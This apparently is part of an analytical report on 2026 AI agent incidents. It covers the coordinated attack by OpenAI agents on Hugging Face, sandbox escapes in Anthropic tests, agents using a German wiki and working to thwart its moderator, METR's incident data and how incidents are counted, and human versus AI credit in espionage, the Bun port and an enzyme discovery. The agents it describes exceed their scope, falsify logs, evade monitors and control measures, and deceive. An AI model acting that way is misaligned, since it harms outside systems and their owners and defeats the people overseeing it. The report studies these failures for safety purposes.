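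The agents recognised that the attack was not part of their assignment. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical objections occasionally changed what they did. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent alerted anyone.

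### Persistence, delegation and joint results

Nobody at OpenAI directed the agents towards Hugging Face or organised their work. The board also lasted longer than the agents using it. After about ten hours, the agent that started the board was running low on budget, and a new agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent the new agent a file of its findings. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to the new agent.

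This persistence depended partly on OpenAI's staff, who unknowingly supplied new participants by launching more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. The new agents could build on tools and results from earlier runs, which were on the board. During the attack, many agents specialised in one line of work, and a few acted as coordinators. They also developed rules for shared tools, such as asking others to hold off or letting them veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign important messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues found 429 valid signatures that 19 agents had made by the end of 13 July.

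The clearest example of a joint result is the agents' discovery of the beginning of the command that started the scorer. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot watch its own grading, and another agent has to receive any report of it. Some agents therefore left behind small programs that would report to the board during grading, although this risked failing their own tasks and they gained nothing from the report. After several failures, about half a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare the attempt that revealed the beginning of the command.

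The claim that no single agent could have succeeded is less certain for other results. Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably have fallen short, but they did not test this by giving one agent the same total budget. The collective also had serious weaknesses. One agent announced a risky action and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Several others used very little data to predict when their computing environments would reset, and were wrong. By 13 July the group had broken into another company while looking for a general way past the scorer, but had still not found one.

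The intrusion is therefore better evidence of persistence and coordination than of the length of task one agent can complete. Seven hundred agents working for one day amount to 16,800 agent-hours. Nobody has measured how long a skilled human team would have needed, so the case cannot be placed on METR's time-horizon scale. Success by hundreds of agents also does not establish that one of them could have done the same.

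### How far the result applies elsewhere

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. After the incident, it built a test of how often models compromise outside systems while working on ExploitGym. In early experiments, that rate fell more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness used in its products. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked.

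These results make a repeat in ordinary use much less likely, but a lower rate per agent may not reduce the risk of a group attack by the same factor. If the hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 participants, about seven would still have taken part. In July, one agent's discovery of exposed credentials was enough to let hundreds of others follow. OpenAI does not say whether its new test included a message board full of other agents' discoveries.

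Another reason for caution is that the unreleased model's behaviour may not be typical of other models. OpenAI had trained it to persist and to collaborate, and some of that training took place while the unintended message board was in use. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. One of them reproduced the main attack and ran commands on a production server, although Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to go further. Another copied some private data. A released model with its safeguards off could therefore carry out parts of the attack, at least after other agents had shown it how.

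Participants were also a small share of the agents launched. If OpenAI had launched 30,000, for example, the 1,200 on the board would be 4% and the 700 attackers a little over 2%. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined. The low overall share mostly reflects how few agents found the board, and is not evidence that agents with the same opportunity usually declined.

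The 90% figure is not a general measure of propensity either. Most of these agents probably had impossible tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. As in AISI's July incident, the runs were not independent, because the agents read the same messages and followed one another's example. A second group of agents on a sound test might never start such an attack or might start one just as quickly, and one event is not enough to tell which is more likely.

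### Reliability of the records

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the main message board. To check whether the collection was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and a likely or certain sender in six more. The 95% interval for this result is roughly 95% to almost 100%, so few agents that posted on the board can be missing. Many transcripts have gaps, though, and the investigators estimate that they have a bit over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI estimated that an earlier collection of about 285 transcripts covered only around 30% of the attack.

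The agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, so that the recorded command or its output differs from what happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the method. Their search missed some, including one by the agent that started the board, and a more careful alteration would be harder to find. The agents showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, so investigators can sometimes compare it with the recorded commands and outputs.

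OpenAI's report states that no attempt OpenAI observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless its graders and monitors use a different record. This matters beyond this case because monitoring depends on a log that agents cannot change.

AI tools based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. They produced over a thousand pages, of which three people could check only part. Wijk and colleagues say the tools were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The tools also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code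 to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The investigators saw no sign that the tools were lying but were not confident they would have noticed.

Some findings depend little on these tools. Hugging Face identified the intrusion from its own systems before anyone had connected it with OpenAI, and the credentials and other technical traces it found matched those in OpenAI's investigation. These records would match even if the agents had edited their transcripts. The accounts differ on some details, such as the number of exposed user credentials in the discovery of 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. But the intrusion, its approximate dates and the main systems reached are well established.

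The scale of the communication is also well established, because the messages survive and a simple text search identified most of the agents that used the board. The figure of 700 attackers is less exact because it comes from an AI classifier, but even if it is off by one or two hundred, hundreds still took part. The assignments, replies and signed messages are direct evidence of coordination.

Claims about motive are less well supported. Many messages and passages of reasoning indicate that the agents' general aim was to pass the test by deception, and both investigations concluded this. The split between agents trying to understand the scorer and those looking for answers comes from an AI classification that nobody checked in detail. Claims that something did not happen have the weakest support. The searches found little effort to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks, but similar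 searches had overlooked altered records. Such searches can show that this behaviour was not both common and obvious, but they cannot rule out rare or well-hidden cases.

### A major warning or a failure of containment

The main evidence for treating the intrusion as a major warning comes from the findings of Cotra and her co-investigators. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to cooperate, knew they were exceeding their task and kept going for days. Almost all of the agents on the board joined once the attack looked promising, and none alerted a person. OpenAI's own security analysis also supports this view. It describes the event as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and advises other organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction.

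SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes more familiar recommendations, to isolate any system that runs untrusted code and to limit what each set of credentials can do. It considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new, but not its methods. OpenAI's report contains much evidence for this view. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one set of credentials for the software store. Staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue, and the rebuilt store still had serious flaws when testing resumed. OpenAI has since begun monitoring written reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

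Test design also contributed, because far fewer agents would have had a reason to look for help without the unsolved tasks. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages from other agents.

Earlier incidents suggest that this combination was not rare. In May, during ordinary training, agents had run into blocked tasks, left messages for one another and reached the internet. In June, they had taken over the software store. The agents that OpenAI detected on 19 July ran on a different model. A breach of another company on this scale may have needed unusual circumstances, but the behaviour that led to it had appeared repeatedly.

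Poor containment explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face better than it explains why they tried. Whether the containment held also depended partly on the agents' ability. OpenAI's network rules denied the agents direct internet access, and the agents got around those rules partly by finding previously unknown flaws. A weaker model in the same environment might not have got out, so containment has to improve as models become more capable.

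Tests in a secure sandbox can help separate the two explanations, because they record attempts even when an attack cannot succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped frequently in OpenAI's later test, so the tendency was not confined to the unreleased model. GPT-6 Astra did better, which suggests that developers can reduce the tendency, at least in the form OpenAI tested.

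## Other unauthorised actions by AI agents and what incident counts show

OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted others to look for similar cases. Anthropic began searching its old test transcripts two days later, and by September volunteers were searching the web for traces of agents. The announcements came between July and September 2026, but the earliest case dated from January.

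These are the best-documented cases of 2026 apart from that intrusion and AISI's tests on the live internet:

| Agent | Task and setting | What it did | Known harm | Who established the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Security test | Gained administrator access to an outside system | Changed settings and read personal information | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Security test, four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | Took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records | Anthropic |
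| Claude Mythos 5 | Security test | Published a malicious software package | Package ran on 15 outside systems, and the agent entered a security company's database | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Security test | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access until the agent stopped | Anthropic |
| OpenAI model | Security test | Broke into a real website with the same name as its fictional target | Access to the site's data | Irregular |
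| OpenAI agents | Timed web research | Turned a German programming wiki into a message board | About 17,000 edits, which a moderator had to clean up | Outside researchers, later confirmed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model | Task with results to be posted on Slack | Got round its sandbox to post on GitHub | None reported | OpenAI |
| OpenClaw agent | Booking a gym class for a user | Broke into the gym's administrative system | Interfered with the waiting list | Unclear |

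Less is public about several other cases. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reports that Meta found its models had also broken into companies from supposedly sealed environments, but it gives no further details. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists an Australian government healthcare site among the targets of agents. It also lists an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI said the agents at RubyGems carried out only "benign tasks". These accounts are too brief to establish why the agents acted as they did.

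### Tests that left real systems within reach

Irregular built the test environments in all four Anthropic cases and in the OpenAI case. According to the instructions, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude got into the first three organisations with basic techniques. These cases are therefore not evidence that the models could have escaped from a properly sealed sandbox.

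They are better evidence of endurance. Each run in Anthropic's cases involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, most of them attempts to get its package published. It needed an email address to open an account, looked for a phone number to get the address, and tried to find money to pay for the number, before finding a free email service that worked.

The agents' propensity to act without authorisation is harder to judge, because Anthropic had told them to attack something and had wrongly told them they were offline. In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had regularly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic assumed that Claude believed this. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes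 the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

Anthropic changed its view after experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Its researchers showed each result from the run in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be probable signs of a real system. During the run, however, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

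The researchers also restarted the run shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the sandbox about 45% of the time, much as before. When the researchers added one line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

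A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but less often after a few turns. The model stopped immediately in 90% of continuations when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. These results suggest that Mythos 5 usually responded to a plain, recent statement, but strong circumstantial evidence had little effect on its actions. Like AISI's reruns of the same model, these results do not measure how often it would begin an attack.

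The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The internal research model stopped by itself once it realised that it had entered a real system, and Anthropic cited this in July as grounds for cautious optimism. In most later reruns, however, the model carried on. A single run in which an agent stops is therefore weak evidence that it would usually stop.

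In the January case, the early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task when it could not reach its target, according to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), which summarises an article from the news site SecurityWeek. Anthropic says the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort. Giving the model a way to report that the task was impossible might have prevented this incident, whatever the model's tendencies.

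### Clear limits and vague requests

The German wiki case is better evidence of agents' willingness to exceed a limit than of their skill. OpenAI's agents were working on timed tasks that required finding information online. Their environment was supposed to let them read the web but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). The agents found they could edit DseWiki, a little-used site for programmers, and began using it to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions.

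Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator noticed and removed them on 2 June, but agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and started making backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst in early July. Fortune (2026) reports that it stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from people or entities linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had shut the agents down.

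Editing an open wiki takes little skill, and Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) says the wider activity did not amount to hacking. The first edits may also be weak evidence of propensity, if the agents did not know that OpenAI meant to prevent them from writing. The backup copies are stronger evidence, because by then the agents could see that somebody was removing their pages and they worked to thwart the removals.

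An internal OpenAI model was instructed to post results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, the model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could propose a code change publicly on GitHub. The case is evidence of both capability and propensity, because the model found a way out of the sandbox and disregarded an explicit instruction. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the number of similar runs without a violation is unknown.

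A user asked an OpenClaw agent to book him into a gym class, and the agent broke into the gym's administrative system. The user did not say how to book the class, but most people would understand such a request to exclude breaking in, so vague wording explains only part of what happened. The case matters because it occurred in ordinary use, where no tester had told the agent to attack anything.

An incident can have more than one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of factor: system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction; and cognitive factors, such as a misunderstood request. All three may have contributed to the Mythos 5 case: training that had not removed a tendency to take risks for a task, a false statement about internet access, and a biased reading of the evidence. Opus 4.7 likewise had an open connection,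 a target with a real company's name, and no statement of which systems it was allowed to attack.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on the influence of training, in which Anthropic deliberately created a worse model by training it in 80 real training environments where it could gain rewards by cheating. The model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Cheating in training can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, although the experiment does not establish that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic later searched for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one.

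The cause affects which remedy is likely to work. Sealing the test environment would have prevented all four Anthropic incidents without changing the models. It would not help with an agent that needs internet access for its job, such as one that books gym classes. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

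### METR's collection of 44 incidents

METR had been gathering cases since before the summer. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Few of them came from the private records of the four companies it covered (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the sources:

| Source | Incidents |
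|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Reports that participating companies shared anonymously | 2 |

METR did not select these cases to be representative. Its tests had produced more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, and it chose the 18 that seemed most interesting after a quick review. An AI agent searched public documents for other cases, and METR kept those with enough detail. It left out tests designed to provoke misconduct. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic, which probably reflects how much the company publishes in its system cards. The lack of public incidents from Google and Meta in the collection does not show that their agents behave better.

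METR graded each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers based on the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest covers conduct within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier according to how hard the overreach would have been for a person to carry out, or how hard the deception would have been to discover.

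Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the incidents involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all of them. However, an agent that erased the evidence would be less likely to appear in a collection of known incidents. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

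METR drew on the incidents, capability tests and information about the companies' safeguards. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to complete the work or appear to complete it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

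METR's collection of 44 incidents supports well the claim that such behaviour occurs in several models and situations, since a few well-documented cases are enough to show that. The claim that it occurs routinely needs more evidence, and METR's measured cheating rates support it better than the incidents do. Nobody can calculate a rate from the collection, because METR selected the cases and has no total number of runs to divide them by.

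### What a public database includes

The OECD's incident monitor classifies an event as an incident if an AI system led to harm, and as a hazard if it could lead to harm. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives unauthorised access caused by a malfunction as the reason for including Anthropic's cases. Unlike METR's rule, the OECD's does not depend on what the agent knew.

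METR's collection covers an agent that fakes a test result and is caught a minute later, even if no harm could have followed. It does not cover an agent that damages a company's records through an honest mistake, though the OECD's monitor does. Anthropic's change of mind about Mythos 5 shows how much can depend on interpretation. If the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it did not knowingly overstep, but METR's definition fits much better if that belief was a rationalisation. The number of recorded incidents could therefore rise after someone rereads an old transcript.

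Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use a broad definition of "incident" that covers events that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. This includes near misses, which can warn of worse events, but people may disagree about what could have happened.

Public databases can also count one event several times. The OECD's monitor has three entries on the German wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the activity to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. Both entries have AI-generated summaries and wrong dates. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki incident with the Hugging Face attack, which an August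 OECD entry had already combined with Anthropic's cases. A chart of entries by year of occurrence could show a steady problem since 2023, although there was only one episode, in 2026.

Even in a careful investigation, the number of incidents depends on the unit counted. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, because four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. The wiki counts as one incident if the unit is a website, about 17,000 if it is an edit, and thousands if it is an agent. Any of these units can be reasonable if it is used consistently.

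### Exposure

Incident counts also need to be compared with the amount of agent activity. If known incidents caused by agents rise from five in one year to 20 in the next, while the number of runs rises from one million to ten million, the count quadruples but the rate falls 60%, from five to two per million runs. That drop could be partly due to chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, at least five of the 25 incidents would fall in the first year about 7% of the time.

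Growth on this scale is realistic. OpenAI's agents ran for eleven times as long per researcher in October 2026 as in May. At a constant hourly incident rate, the company should have expected about eleven times as many incidents per researcher from this work.

The choice of denominator can greatly change the incident rate. In July Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and counted seven such runs, or one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because the wider search included training runs, logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to security. In most of these, the agent had much less reason to break into anything.

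The first denominator may also be too large. Anthropic's July report does not state how many of the 141,006 runs had an open internet connection. If only 600 did, the incident rate among runs where an incident was possible was 1%. A company about to put the same models online without safeguards would need that rate, while a company that isolates its environments from the internet would need to know how often the isolation fails.

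Runs also differ in length and purpose. A 30-hour run gives an agent many more chances to overstep than a two-minute one, so counting hours or actions often measures exposure better than counting runs. Anthropic considers security tests unusually likely to produce incidents, because they reward persistence and creative workarounds, and because testers run them thousands of times. A developer that doubled its security testing could therefore see more incidents even if every model behaved as before.

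The same problem affects attempts to find causes by comparing incidents. IST found that the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases shared three conditions: testers had switched off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. These are plausible causes, and removing any of them would probably have reduced the harm. But measuring their effect would require comparing incidents with uneventful runs, many of which probably took place under the same conditions.

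### Detection

Known incidents are only those that somebody finds and reports. A simple formula separates the influences on the count:

known incidents = runs × incidents per run × share detected × share published

If 50 incidents happen every year, and people detect and publish 10% of them in the first year and 40% in the second, the count rises from five to 20 even though the agents' behaviour has not changed. In the earlier example, where the runs increased tenfold, a fourfold improvement in detection would mean that the true rate had fallen by 90%. If detection had instead fallen by three quarters, perhaps because agents had learned to hide their actions, the true rate would have risen by 60%.

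The 2026 cases include clear examples of improved detection. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished. A company that checks one transcript in 20 has a 5% chance of catching an incident confined to a single run. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed the intrusion. Even the first special search missed the January incident, because it had left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found the incident in August while assembling material for METR.

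The wiki followed the same pattern. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found it in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agent activity, according to Reuters. Within days of their report, others had identified at least 12 more sites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more. The number of known sites rose quickly in September, but the agents had used them months earlier.

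Monitoring can also miss the most serious incidents. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly stated that its environment was simulated, so the monitor judged that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

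Developers also decide what to classify as an incident. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI saw the wiki activity as another instance of misalignment it had already documented, and said the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. If OpenAI or its competitors adopt a standard, the number of reported incidents will probably rise at first for that reason alone.

### Data that would settle whether rates are rising

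To tell whether agents are overstepping more often, researchers would need the number of runs and hours for each model, split between testing, training and ordinary use. They would also need to know how many of those runs had internet access, live credentials or reduced safeguards. Incident records would have to use the same definition of an incident and the same unit for counting, and state when each incident happened and when it was discovered.

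Detection has to stay constant too. A developer could run its current monitors over transcripts from earlier years and compare the incident rates they find. Planting known examples of misconduct among the transcripts would show what share the monitors catch. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a step in this direction, found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity, but finding those four is weak evidence of how many unknown ones it missed.

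Companies have published few of these figures. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had declined to count how often its models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or testing. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked the company for a list of every case in which its agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation. Such a list would help, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

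Controlled tests can provide part of the answer sooner, because every model faces the same situation and the same monitor. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, always after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. AISI found the opposite trend for OpenAI's models in its own simulation, where GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope software more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tendency to take such actions may therefore be falling in Anthropic's models and rising in OpenAI's, and the number of real incidents will also depend on how often agents get the opportunity.

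## How much of the work was the AI's: espionage, software and science

Companies have credited AI models with most of the labour in an espionage campaign, the rewriting of a large program, the discovery of an enzyme system and the proofs of hundreds of theorems. Unlike in the incidents described so far, people got what they asked for in these cases, and the dispute is over how much of the work the AI did. To judge such a claim, readers need to know who set the goal, who split it into steps, who corrected errors, how many attempts failed and who checked the result.

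The percentage of steps an AI carried out does not show who made the important decisions. Suppose a couple uses an agent to buy a house. The agent reads 60 listings, sends 20 enquiries and compares 10 survey reports, which makes 90 steps. The couple takes ten: they choose the town, set the budget, pick five houses to visit, decide which one to bid for, name the price and sign the contract. The agent did 90% of the steps, but the couple made every decision that determined which house they bought. If the agent's log counted each web page separately, its 90 steps might become 900 and its share would rise to about 99%, even though it had done the same work.

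The same count could also greatly understate the agent's role. If the couple accepted the first house on the agent's list without reading further, the agent would in effect have chosen the house.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers who were using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently.

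Human operators chose the targets and built the framework that moved each attack from one phase to the next. They got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. They also decided whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. Within the framework, Claude divided the attack into small technical tasks for other copies of itself. Between the operators' decisions, it mapped networks, wrote and tested attack code, tried out credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value.

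Anthropic gives typical times for two parts of the work. Finding and exploiting a weakness took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. In both cases the operator's share of the working time was between 1% and 14%.

In ten minutes, an operator could read a summary and make a real choice, or approve everything unread. Anthropic does not say how often the operators rejected Claude's proposals. If they rejected most of them, they were steering the campaign closely, but if they accepted all of them, Claude's recommendations largely decided what happened after the choice of target.

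Claude also made mistakes that the operators had to catch. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. For example, it claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also makes the 80% to 90% estimate harder to interpret, because the estimate may include wasted steps, such as trying useless passwords, which would inflate Claude's share of the work.

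The report does not define the unit behind the percentage or publish the counts. Anthropic inferred the share from the pace of the activity, the volume of requests and the pattern of use. At its peak the campaign ran several operations per second, too fast for a person to have typed each command. But ordinary scanning software also works at that speed, and the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so the pace is better evidence of automation than of decisions by Claude.

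Anthropic's records would also omit any planning, checking or manual intrusion that the group did without Claude, which would make the human share look too small. The group appears to have handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, and their work would be missing too.

Other defenders cannot easily fill these gaps because the public report contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, to look for in their own systems. Anthropic says it notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Those organisations may be able to confirm parts of the account that the public cannot.

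Some retellings overstate Anthropic's claim. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says Claude carried out 80% to 90% "of the operation". Anthropic's figure covers only tactical work, not the choice of targets or the decisions to proceed.

The account supports the claim that attackers can use a model to do most of the work of an intrusion, and AISI's later results on simulated networks make that claim more plausible. The account does not describe an AI system running its own espionage campaign. The difference from earlier misuse was that people stepped in less often. In a case Anthropic found in June 2025, people still directed the operations throughout.

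Anthropic has continued to report on misuse. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of malware and attackers, links 37 of Anthropic's case labels to the company's September 2026 report. The number of cases does not measure autonomy, since a person may direct anywhere from almost none to all of the steps in a case.

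### The port of Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in the programming language Zig in 2021 and moved it to another language, Rust, in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He also discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him. The port took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are set procedures that run many copies of Claude at once.

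Sumner was the only engineer supervising the agents, and he changed how they worked as problems appeared. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how he banned slow commands, including Cargo, Rust's build tool. When progress was still too slow, he divided the translation into four parts and assigned 16 copies of Claude to each. These 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Each change had to pass two reviews that looked for reasons to reject it.

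None of the finished translation compiled at first. It had about 1,600 errors, or one for every 335 lines of the original. Claude fixed them in about 12 hours, with Sumner directing it from one section of the program to the next. The compiler found these errors automatically, so the agents did not need a person to tell them what was wrong.

Much of the hard work of writing the software had already been done in the old program. Its code recorded the designers' decisions about what every function should do, and was divided into files that Sumner could distribute among agents. Bun also had a large set of tests to check whether the new version behaved like the old one. Agents working on open research questions had none of these advantages, and they failed mainly in choosing an approach.

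Claude's main contribution was therefore labour. A programmer who translated 1,000 lines a day would need 535 working days, or more than two years, to do the same job. Few companies would spend that much on translating a program that already worked, so cheap labour may have made the project possible. But the project is weak evidence that agents could have designed Bun.

*Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, published by devtake, reports that the Rust version passed 99.8% of Bun's tests by 9 May, and puts the port at 960,000 lines and six days. The larger line count may be for the new code instead of the old, and work continued after the six days. Sumner warned at the time that he would very probably throw all the code away. Passing the tests did not settle whether the new version was worth keeping, and he made that decision himself.

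Sumner kept the Rust port of Bun. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed Claude Code program and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. This is good outside evidence that the code works in practice, but it does not show how much of the code Sumner corrected. One successful port is also too little evidence to estimate a success rate.

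### The ART enzyme system

Unlike a software port, a scientific discovery has no correct answer to copy, so it is harder to tell whether an AI system found something by itself. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the first result from its new biology laboratory was an enzyme system found in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

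Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to a gene for a known enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. According to Anthropic, people wrote the initial instructions and ran the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to pursue.

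Earlier studies had already identified the system's enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic credits Claude with recognising that the repeats and the second protein belonged to the same system, which it named ART. Nobody yet knows what ART does. The results appeared as a preprint, before peer review.

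Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying these enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had made the discovery more than a year before Anthropic credited it to Claude, but had not published it. Over the previous three years, the group had also used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with them. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

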